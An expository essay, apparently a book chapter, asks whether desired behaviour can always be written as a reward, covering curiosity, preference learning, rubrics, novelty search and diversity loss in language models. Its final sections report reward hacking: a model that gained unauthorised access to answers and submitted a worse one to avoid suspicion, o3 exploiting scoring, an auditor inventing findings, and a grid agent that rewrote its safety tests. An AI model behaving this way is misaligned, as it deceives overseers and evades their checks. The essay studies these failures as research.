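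They also argue that an infinite penalty for dying would not have the same effect as their objective, because it would drive the agent as far from danger as possible. That holds where accidents can happen by chance. If the results of actions are certain and only dying is penalised, all safe policies score equally, so the agent need not stay far from danger. Unlike their objective, though, the penalty still wouldn't favour varied behaviour.

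A defender of the cost hypothesis can account for the coin toss by redefining the action. If the agent's action is to choose the odds and the environment makes the draw, the entropy depends only on the action chosen. The objective is again an expected sum of ordinary rewards, as long as the reward function takes the odds as an input. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' own theory also uses a sum. They prove that entropy is the only measure of variety that adds up along a path and meets two other mild conditions.

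Seeking variety also differs from curiosity, because an agent that maximises entropy does so regardless of whether it is learning anything. Moreno-Bote and colleagues concede that it would play forever on a roulette wheel with a huge number of possible bets.

### Questions and self-chosen goals

Much human curiosity is about a particular question. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of someone reading a mystery novel. The reader acts to find the answer (directedness), loses interest in the question once it is answered (cessation when satisfied) and may forget it if distracted (transience). Afterwards they go back to the bookshop for another mystery (voluntary exposure), and they prefer subjects that build on what they already know (coherent long-term learning).

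Ady and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards fit this pattern poorly. The agent gets the reward only after seeing something new, so it learns to return to a place that is no longer new. For the reader of the novel, that would mean rereading the page that revealed the murderer. Ady and colleagues built a simple reinforcement learning agent with three of the five properties, and it learned to go back to its equivalent of the bookshop. They wrote the rules for recognising a question worth asking, which is the hard part, by hand. The result suggests that rewards and values can accommodate specific curiosity, but it doesn't show how to write the reward in general.

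Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent might choose its own goals. Each goal g gives a reward of 1 in one chosen state and 0 elsewhere. A *subjective function* scores the possible goals by a rule that depends on the agent itself, and Gershman's main example is the expected prediction error:

U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)

V(g) is the expected discounted reward from pursuing the goal g, and V̂(g) is the agent's current estimate of that value. Suppose V and V̂ are both 0.9 for a maze the agent has mastered, 0.6 and 0.2 for a new maze, and both 0 for an impossible maze. The scores are 0, 0.4 and 0, so the agent picks the new maze. An agent that maximised value alone would keep running the mastered maze.

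The formula comes from adding up the errors r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) along the agent's path, where all the estimates cancel except the first. The estimate therefore acts like the numbers Φ that a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policies. While its estimate stays fixed, the agent differs from an ordinary reward maximiser only in which goal it chooses, and it pursues that goal in exactly the same way.

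Gershman supports this division with experiments by Chu and Schulz on children aged four and five. The children all walked straight to the box when the experimenters told them to fetch some stickers, but most followed a spiral marked on the floor when invited to play. Following the spiral is an inefficient way to get stickers, but it makes sense if the child's goal is to walk the spiral.

Expected prediction error favours only outcomes that are better than the agent expected. Gershman notes that other methods, including one from 2025 by Griesbach and D'Eramo, reward large errors in either direction, which can attract an agent to outcomes worse than it expected. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and leaves open how well it would scale to a vast number of goals.

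### Rewards that depend on what the agent knows

A reader finds a page that answers their question rewarding only the first time they read it. The page and the act of reading it are the same the second time, so a reward that depends only on the environment's state must be the same for both readings. The objection from curiosity is correct to that extent, and it refutes any version of the cost hypothesis that requires such a reward.

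Curiosity still fits the broader version of the hypothesis. Apart from any randomness in its learning, what an agent knows depends on its history and its learning method, so a reward for learning is a reward on histories. Schmidhuber writes the objective of pure curiosity as an expected sum of future rewards given the history so far. Gershman concedes that adding the agent's internal state turns the choice of goals into an ordinary decision problem, but defends treating that choice separately because doing so makes the search smaller. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the algorithms work the same way whether rewards are intrinsic or extrinsic. The state can describe the inside of the animal or robot as well as its surroundings.

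Including knowledge in the state creates a bigger problem than adding the robot's last direction. Trial and error relies on meeting similar situations again, and Ady and colleagues observe that a learner can return to a place but not, in any useful sense, to an earlier state of knowledge. If the state leaves out knowledge, rewards shrink for no apparent reason, and Schmidhuber notes that traditional algorithms are not guaranteed to be optimal in that case.

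The agent can also affect the reward by changing how it learns. If it is rewarded for every gain in knowledge and can erase its memory, it could collect reward forever by learning and forgetting the same fact. If the penalty for forgetting equals the reward for learning, each cycle adds up to zero, provided that future rewards are not discounted. Gershman's score has a similar safeguard, because an agent that imagined every state was rewarding would expect no pleasant surprises.

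Unlike a copying cost, a formula for learning progress is short and produces behaviour that nobody specified in advance. But it doesn't specify which knowledge is worth having. One bit of compression from a pattern in wallpaper counts as much as one bit from a pattern in the planets' orbits, so a designer who wants an agent to study the planets has to include that preference in the cost.

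## Intuition and artistry: standards nobody can write down

Herlau's other two doubts about the cost hypothesis, intuition and artistry, concern cases where people can't say what they want. Intuition can mean acting well without calculating, which is no problem for the hypothesis. It can also mean recognising good work without being able to explain what makes it good, which is more of a problem.

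### Skill without calculation

A chess master often sees a good move at a glance and a goalkeeper dives before there is time to calculate, and neither seems to be minimising anything.

But the hypothesis concerns which behaviour someone wants, not how the agent produces it. With equal weights on error and effort, the best controller for the cart described earlier applies a push equal to 0.62 times the distance to the mark. It computes this push with one multiplication, without storing the cost or comparing alternatives, yet no other controller has a lower total cost.

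Game-playing programs come closer to human intuition. AlphaZero learned a *value function* from the results of its games alone. This function is a neural network that estimates the final result from a board position (the cost-to-go with its sign reversed). Its output is only a number, and a programmer who inspects the network will not easily find out why one position scores 0.7 and another 0.4. AlphaZero also searches ahead, but it relies on these estimates for positions it has no time to play out. Maximising a reward can therefore produce something that looks a lot like intuition, whether or not human intuition develops in the same way.

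### Inferring a cost from demonstrations

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used *tacit knowledge* to mean what people know but cannot put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was recognising a familiar face in a crowd. Someone who knows good driving in this way can't write a cost for it. A suitable cost may still exist, which is all the hypothesis claims, but a designer who has no way of finding it can't use it.

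*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations to search for a standard that nobody can write down. An expert performs the task, and a program looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. The program can then train an agent on that reward.

Suppose someone steers the delivery robot by remote control without knowing how many steps, c, a soaking is worth. In the original yard, the short route has a cost of 4 + c and the dry route has a cost of 7. The person takes the dry route, so c is at least 3. In another yard, the short route is the same but the dry route takes 9 steps. The person drives through the puddle, so c is at most 5. Each new yard can narrow the range without the person having to name a number.

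The inference depends on its assumptions. If the person failed to notice the second puddle, the upper limit of 5 is wrong. If the person avoided the first puddle because a dog was asleep beside it, no value of c is right, because the program was fitting a cost that counts only steps and soakings. The method also needs someone who can demonstrate the behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that people would find it hard to demonstrate how to control a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own.

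### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who can neither perform a behaviour nor describe it may still be able to choose between two examples. A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts how people would judge a behaviour and serves as its reward. The usual version assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) is the total reward the model gives to example A. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

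Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting R until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. If people prefer A to B three times in four, A's R is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If they also prefer B to C three times in four, C is another 1.1 points lower, and the model must predict that they will prefer A to C nine times in ten. Nobody states a standard, but the formula assumes that one scale underlies all the choices.

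Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as one they couldn't compare. A neural network learned rewards from the choices made so far, while a reinforcement learning program used those rewards to train the robot, which produced new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

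Two details show what the method needs. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without that allowance, the formula expects a wrong answer to a comparison with a gap of 10 points only once in about 22,000 tries, so a single slip could distort the rewards badly. They also kept collecting comparisons throughout training. When they gathered all of them at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. (Trained agents can also exploit the errors of a reward model.)

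The backflip is weaker evidence about tacit standards than it looks, because its standard can be written down. Christiano and colleagues chose tasks for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand, but *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compares its own method with a handwritten backflip reward, taken from their work, that increases with the number of flips the robot completes in a given time. The experiment still shows that judging a behaviour can be easier than writing a reward for it.

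Later work taught harder flips. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward that depended only on the current state failed, because one moment of the motion doesn't show how many times the robot has already turned. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) obtained a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. Its users compared groups of clips, so each decision supplied several preferences.

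### Written rubrics

Reward models became a common tool for training language models. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that this is impossible for the vast majority of real tasks. One response is the *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second language model checks one by one. Rubrics spread quickly in 2025 and 2026.

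*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common scoring method in which each criterion has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the merits present and the faults avoided, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. A rubric for stories might give 3 to a consistent narrator, 2 to an ending that earlier events prepare, and −1 to explaining the moral. A story with a consistent narrator, an unprepared ending and an explained moral scores 3/6. Cutting the explanation raises the score to 4/6.

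A rubric has to put the standard into words, which Polanyi thought people often could not do. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that open-ended requests lead to vague rubrics. Carelessly narrowing the requests introduced references to things that don't exist, so every answer failed and the model had nothing to learn from. They instead rewrite each request as a question about a specific scenario, which a rubric can grade. This makes training possible by replacing the original task with one whose standard somebody can state.

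Rubrics have also become less fixed. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a progression from broad principles to separate rubrics for each request, and then to rubrics that change during training. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares the answers a model gives with and without access to the rubric, and uses the difference to adjust the criteria. A changing rubric suits people who discover what they want as they see more answers. *EvoRS* also notes that the step that combines the separate verdicts into one number has mostly stayed the same.

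The result still depends on the taste of the judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models acting as judges favour longer answers, their own writing and text they can easily predict. In one study it cites, a model judging creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human work. Adding "is original" to a rubric will not help much if the model applying the rubric has this preference.

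### What averaging over judges loses

Suppose readers choose story A over story B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4 points. Every reader might lean slightly towards A, or 60% of readers might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. A single reward gives the same gap in both cases, and an agent that maximises it writes A for everyone. In the second case, 40% of readers always get the story they like less.

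Averaging scores can also favour a work that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half the readers give an experimental story 10 and a traditional one 2, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a bland story 7. The averages are 6, 6 and 7, so the bland story wins. Giving each reader their favourite would raise the average to 10. An ordinary reward can express that policy if the state includes who the reader is, so the loss comes from pooling the judges rather than from using a reward.

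In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in existing systems. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of comparable quality overall. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current methods tend to assume a single, shared idea of quality.

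Christiano and colleagues left out of their data every pair of clips that a judge marked as impossible to compare, so some disagreement was lost before the reward was fitted. The fitted reward still gives both clips a number, so it either ranks one above the other or scores them equally. The completeness that utility theory requires therefore comes from how the researchers handled the data, and the judge's answer that the clips can't be compared has no effect.

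### Art as a by-product of compression

In artistry, there may not yet be a standard for anyone to recognise. A painter may find out what a picture should be only by painting it. A successful work can change what its audience wants next, and it may be valuable partly because it breaks the rules people used to judge earlier work. A reward model fitted to past judgements has little basis for scoring such work.

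Schmidhuber builds on the reward for learning progress described earlier, proposing a fixed formula under which the standard keeps changing. An observer finds a thing more beautiful than similar things if they can describe it more briefly. It is interesting only while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions, for example by noticing that every curve in a drawing is part of a circle. Once the observer stops finding them, the drawing becomes boring, though it is still beautiful.

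One of Schmidhuber's drawings, a butterfly beside a vase, consists entirely of such arcs. He writes that finding the patterns behind his drawings took hundreds of failed attempts and was extremely rewarding. The artist therefore gets the same kind of reward as the viewer, and so does a physicist who finds one law for all falling apples. Praise and money are separate, external rewards. On this view, art is a by-product of curiosity and needs no motive of its own.

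The account also explains why tastes differ, and it implies that a theory of good art has to include the observer. A listener should choose a song with a new pattern that they can learn quickly, rather than one they have just heard ten times or one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to them. Schmidhuber suggests that Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most listeners cannot easily hear its structure, and adds that people who have studied its principles tend to like it more.

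This partly answers the objection about changing standards, because the formula can stay the same when fashions change. Once an audience has learned a style, another piece in that style brings little reward, so artists gain by departing from it, as long as the audience can learn the new pattern.

The evidence is thin, however. Schmidhuber supports the theory with examples but reports no measurements of what viewers or listeners learn. People also return for decades to poems they know by heart. They may keep finding new patterns in them, but without an independent measure of what readers learn, that explanation would fit any case. A copying cost has the same weakness. Compression also leaves out what a work is about, and an elegy can matter to its readers because they knew the person who died.

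### Searching without an objective

Even when a standard exists, aiming at it can be a bad way to meet it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. The trap loosens only when the wearer pushes the fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

They tested the idea on robots in simulated mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm copied the best networks with random changes, and the experiment varied only what counted as best. One version selected robots that finished close to the goal. Another, *novelty search*, ignored the goal and selected robots that finished where few others had. It gave a robot the score

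ρ(x) = the average of dist(x, y) over the k results y nearest to x

where x is the robot's finishing position, dist is the squared distance between two positions, and the earlier results come from the current population and an archive of unusual robots. With k = 3 and neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If that robot joins the archive and another then finishes in the same place, the newcomer's nearest neighbours are 0, 1 and 2 units away, and it scores only about 1.7.

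Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard one, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could get there. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

| Maze | Selection for closeness | Selection for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

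In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to find a solution, and selection for closeness needed 56,334. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than selecting at random. Removing two outer walls made novelty search ineffective too, because robots could keep finding new places outside the maze without learning anything about its corridors. The method seems to need an environment that limits how differently robots can behave.

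None of this counts against "reach the goal" as a specification, which Lehman and Stanley used to decide when a run had succeeded. But closeness to the goal failed as a guide for the search, much as a reward for worms alone was a bad guide for the short-sighted bird. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the guidance gets worse as goals become more ambitious. The difficulty is greater for an artist, because nobody can check whether a finished painting has succeeded the way they can check whether a run reached the exit.

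One could reply that novelty search does have an objective, because it selects for a high ρ, its measure of novelty, and a designer has to choose which differences ρ counts. That choice matters a lot. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots at the same distance counted as alike, even on opposite sides of the maze, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

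The reply is that ρ does not specify any behaviour that somebody wants. A finishing position scores well the first time and badly afterwards, so no position is best and the search never settles. Hamidi and Deacon describe the process as a push away from what already exists, in contrast to the pull of a fixed goal. The search produces a varied collection. They think adaptation needs both the push and the pull, and point to "quality-diversity" algorithms, which seek variety between types and good performance within each type.

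With the archive in the state, novelty is an ordinary reward, so the hypothesis can accommodate novelty search. But the search spreads robots all over the maze, and Lehman and Stanley needed a separate test to pick out the one that got through. In art, a person has to make that choice, and their standard may still be tacit.

### Stories written for a learned preference

Language models have provided a large-scale test of what happens when a program optimises creative work against learned preferences. There is some mathematical reason to expect a loss of variety. If readers choose story A over story B 52.5% of the time, their rewards differ by 0.1 points, and a program that only maximises reward writes A every time. Developers often add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy then gives each story a probability proportional to its original probability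 times exp(R/β), where R is the story's reward. If the two stories were equally likely at first and β is 0.05, the trained model still writes A rather than B 88% of the time.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the effect in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. On prompts for stories, the original model scored 6.9 and the fully trained versions about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the trained versions' stories to the original's more than 97% of the time. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the original model, with no reward for creative writing, kept almost all its variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

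Learning to imitate examples also reduced variety. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, one line of models lost 62% of its variety while imitating examples written by two other models, and only another 4% in the later preference stage. A second line lost 38% through imitation and 23% through preferences. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter as much as the use of a reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that a loss of variety is not inevitable, since some models are more varied than the human text they should resemble.

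A fall from 6.9 to 2.6 might even be an improvement, if much of the original variety was incoherence. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, therefore compared models with human authors. They cut 3,353 short stories at four points, 3,023 of them from *The New Yorker*, and had four successive versions of a larger Olmo model continue each one. The author's own continuation served as the standard. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

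| Measure | Authors | Original model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The original model's writing was overwrought and inconsistent, and training overcorrected. Human-written stories from *The New Yorker* and the two less polished collections differ sharply in style, but after training the model continued all three in nearly the same way. This comparison could exaggerate the loss of variety because it sets one model against many writers, but the model's five continuations of the same opening also became much more alike. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse, and they could not isolate which part of the training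 was responsible.

The sameness is easy to see in stories written without much direction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models made by different developers, using requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half contained a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias. That name was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary novels.

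Hamilton and Mimno could examine the training data for one of the four models, an Olmo model. Only 3.0% of the stories in the imitation stage contained any of the 11 words, compared with 8.0% in the preference stage and 10.9% in the final reinforcement learning stage. Copying the most common examples can't explain such a strong tendency. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers, but they did not test this.

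Researchers disagree more about how similar different models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and found that they fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the rest contained many rarer comparisons and did not form a second group.

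Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these passed the original threshold for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither group asked people to answer the same prompts, so it is unclear how much of the excess is specific to machines.

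Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that using a trained model differently is not enough to restore the variety, but the change they tried was switching off its step-by-step reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues reliably increased the measured variety by changing the prompt.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead changes the reward to include the variety within a group of stories. A story's value then depends on the others in its group, as a robot's novelty depended on where other robots had finished. If writing the whole group counts as one action, this is still an ordinary reward, so the cost hypothesis can account for variety. But somebody has to decide which differences between stories count. If a different name is enough, a model can earn the reward by repeating the same lighthouse story and changing only Elias's name.

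## Wrongly written costs and what trained agents pursue

A model that earns its reward for variety by renaming Elias is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the written reward while failing at what the designer wanted. A correct reward may still exist, and the designer may have written a different one. Training can also produce an agent that pursues something other than the written reward.

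OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking, in which an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

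### When raising one reward lowers another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022. It compares the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward that the designer writes down. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies A and B such that

J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A)

where J is a policy's expected total. Switching from A to B then looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can lower the true total.

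Suppose a soaking would destroy the delivery robot, so the true cost of the puddle is three million, but the designer writes 3.1. The dry route is still the best one under both costs. However, wading is better than a dry ramble of 50 steps under the written cost and worse under the true cost, so the pair is hackable. A robot that has so far learned only to ramble would lower its written cost by learning to wade.

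Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent may choose its actions at random with any odds, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same total. A policy's total is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action. For example, if the agent can independently vary the frequencies x and y of two actions, the true reward might be x + y and the proxy x + 0.99y. If x rises by 1 and y falls by 1.005, the proxy rises by about 0.005 and the true reward falls by 0.005. However close the two sets of weights are, some exchange of this kind raises one total and lowers the other, and randomising lets the agent make the exchange as small as necessary. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such exchanges may not be available, and there are non-trivial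 unhackable proxies that don't merely copy the true ranking.

This theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition ignores how much the designer loses, which was almost nothing in the last example. The definition also concerns the whole ranking, so it counts 3.1 and three million as a hackable pair even though a robot that fully minimises either cost behaves perfectly. What is wrong with a proxy determines how bad the best policy for it can be.

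### A reward that leaves something out

The most natural mistake is to leave something out. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a designer who cares about several features of the world, all competing for limited resources, but writes a reward that includes only some of them.

Suppose a gardener has 10 litres of water a day for a vegetable bed and a pond. The bed gets x litres and the pond gets y. The gardener's satisfaction is √(xy), so it is zero if the pond is dry, however well the vegetables grow. A robot does the watering, and its reward is x.

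| Water for the bed (the written reward) | Water for the pond | Gardener's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot starts at 2 litres, its first improvements also help the gardener. Going past 5 litres harms the gardener, but the robot continues because any water left in the pond could still raise its reward. The same applies to any feature that the reward omits and that competes for the resource. When the written reward is at its maximum, that feature must be as low as it can go, because otherwise the agent could trade some of it for more reward. If satisfaction were log x + log y, the gardener's loss would grow without limit as the pond dried up.

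The argument depends on the resource being shared and on the gardener needing both goods. If the pond had its own spring, a reward for watering vegetables would not harm the pond. If satisfaction were x + y/2, draining the pond would be the right decision.

A correction need not be exact. Requiring at least 3 litres for the pond gives a satisfaction of about 4.6. The reward ln x + 0.1 ln y gives the pond far too little weight, but the robot still leaves it 0.9 litres, for a satisfaction of about 2.9. But both corrections require the designer to remember the pond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered letting the designer revise the reward while the robot is working. A gardener who looks at the pond each evening can change the robot's reward before the pond is dry, if the robot moves slowly enough.

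### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer who keeps adding forgotten features to a reward may eventually make it safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information this would take for an extremely capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and assume the agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

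They define a catastrophe as an expected value, measured by the true reward, below some threshold V that lies between two baselines. The first is the best expected value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the result when a fully informed agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such an agent might change the world beyond recognition.

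Their main theorem says that, to avoid a catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [ V log(V/ε) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − ε)) ]

bits of information about the true reward, with logarithms to base 2. Here ε is the value of the second baseline plus half its standard deviation, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible. If each safe outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, the designer needs a list of about a million of them, in the hope that one will be available.

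With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues give an example of a coding agent that involves much larger numbers. An outcome in their example is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Each record might take terabytes to write down, and the list might need millions or billions of them. With V = 0.5, the bracket would reach a terabyte only if ε were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

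Numbers like that are possible only because the theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. People's preferences are not like this, since a short rule such as "don't cut off the hospital" covers an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share one value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if a whole group is as hard to attain as a single outcome in it. I find this step the weakest, because a group as broad as "nobody loses power" would nearly always contain something attainable, so p would be close to 1 and the long list would be unnecessary.

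The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what is attainable, and that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Under these assumptions, the agent is dangerous because it is competent. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any code change accepted.

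They also prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and limit on optimisation does better than the uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The limit works like the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version. This matches the garden example, where a robot that stopped at 5 litres would have been ideal, but a designer can't use the theorem to work out where to stop.

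### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking has become common in language models that work as agents. In 2025, the evaluator METR reported that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

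Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem while training a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were, then tried rewarding success on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor hacked both rewards, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

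The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. This reward was harder to exploit. Half of the training was for calibration, because the auditor raised too many false alarms unless some targets had nothing to hide. The trained auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The researchers found this better reward by watching what went wrong with the earlier ones.

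That method requires the designer to notice the hack. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Does a trained agent aim at its reward?

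The boat and this model both scored well in ways their designers didn't intend, but the boat had no concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The boat did only the first. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by not cheating on a coding test because it expects a grader to catch it. That model does what the designer wants, but it may stop if it no longer expects to be caught.

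In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, by default, aim at reward. In many algorithms, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the agent. If an action earns more than expected, the program strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the agent may never observe the number. Betley (2026) quotes an example that goes back to Turner in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. A robot that earns reward for collecting rubbish may end up with a pattern such as "if rubbish appears near the centre of view, grab it". Because such patterns respond to rubbish rather than reward, the robot has no particular reason to break into the computer that stores its reward and set the number to its maximum.

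Training does select for reward, since engineers keep the algorithms and policies that score well. It's therefore reasonable to say that the agent's job is to maximise reward, but that doesn't settle what the agent will do when pursuing rubbish and pursuing reward require different actions.

Another objection is that some agents, such as AlphaZero, plan explicitly. Something close to the reward guides every decision such an agent makes, but it is still a learned estimate, and the agent follows that estimate even when it is wrong about an unfamiliar position.

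The objection I find most serious is that a knowledgeable agent, such as a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning, may work out that it is in training and what the grader probably checks. Training can then also strengthen the pattern "find out what the grader rewards and do it", which raises the score in almost every task. Turner's argument shows that an agent can score well without this pattern, but not that training will fail to produce it.

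### Changing what a model believes about its grader

This is hard to test by watching a model at work, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically when the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and the users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly prefers more often than the other copy does, the model is serving the grader.

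The two parties' wishes must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and a model might infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. One model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that only EU law supposedly required, because it reasoned that the leadership would surely endorse the law. The researchers used documents rather than instructions in the prompt because a capable model may recognise an instruction as a test.

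To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, and the original model already favoured the grader.

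They then applied the method to four successive stages of a training run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairings of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. In the pairings that included the grader, the model increasingly sided with it as training went on. This increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. When the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another, the results changed comparatively little.

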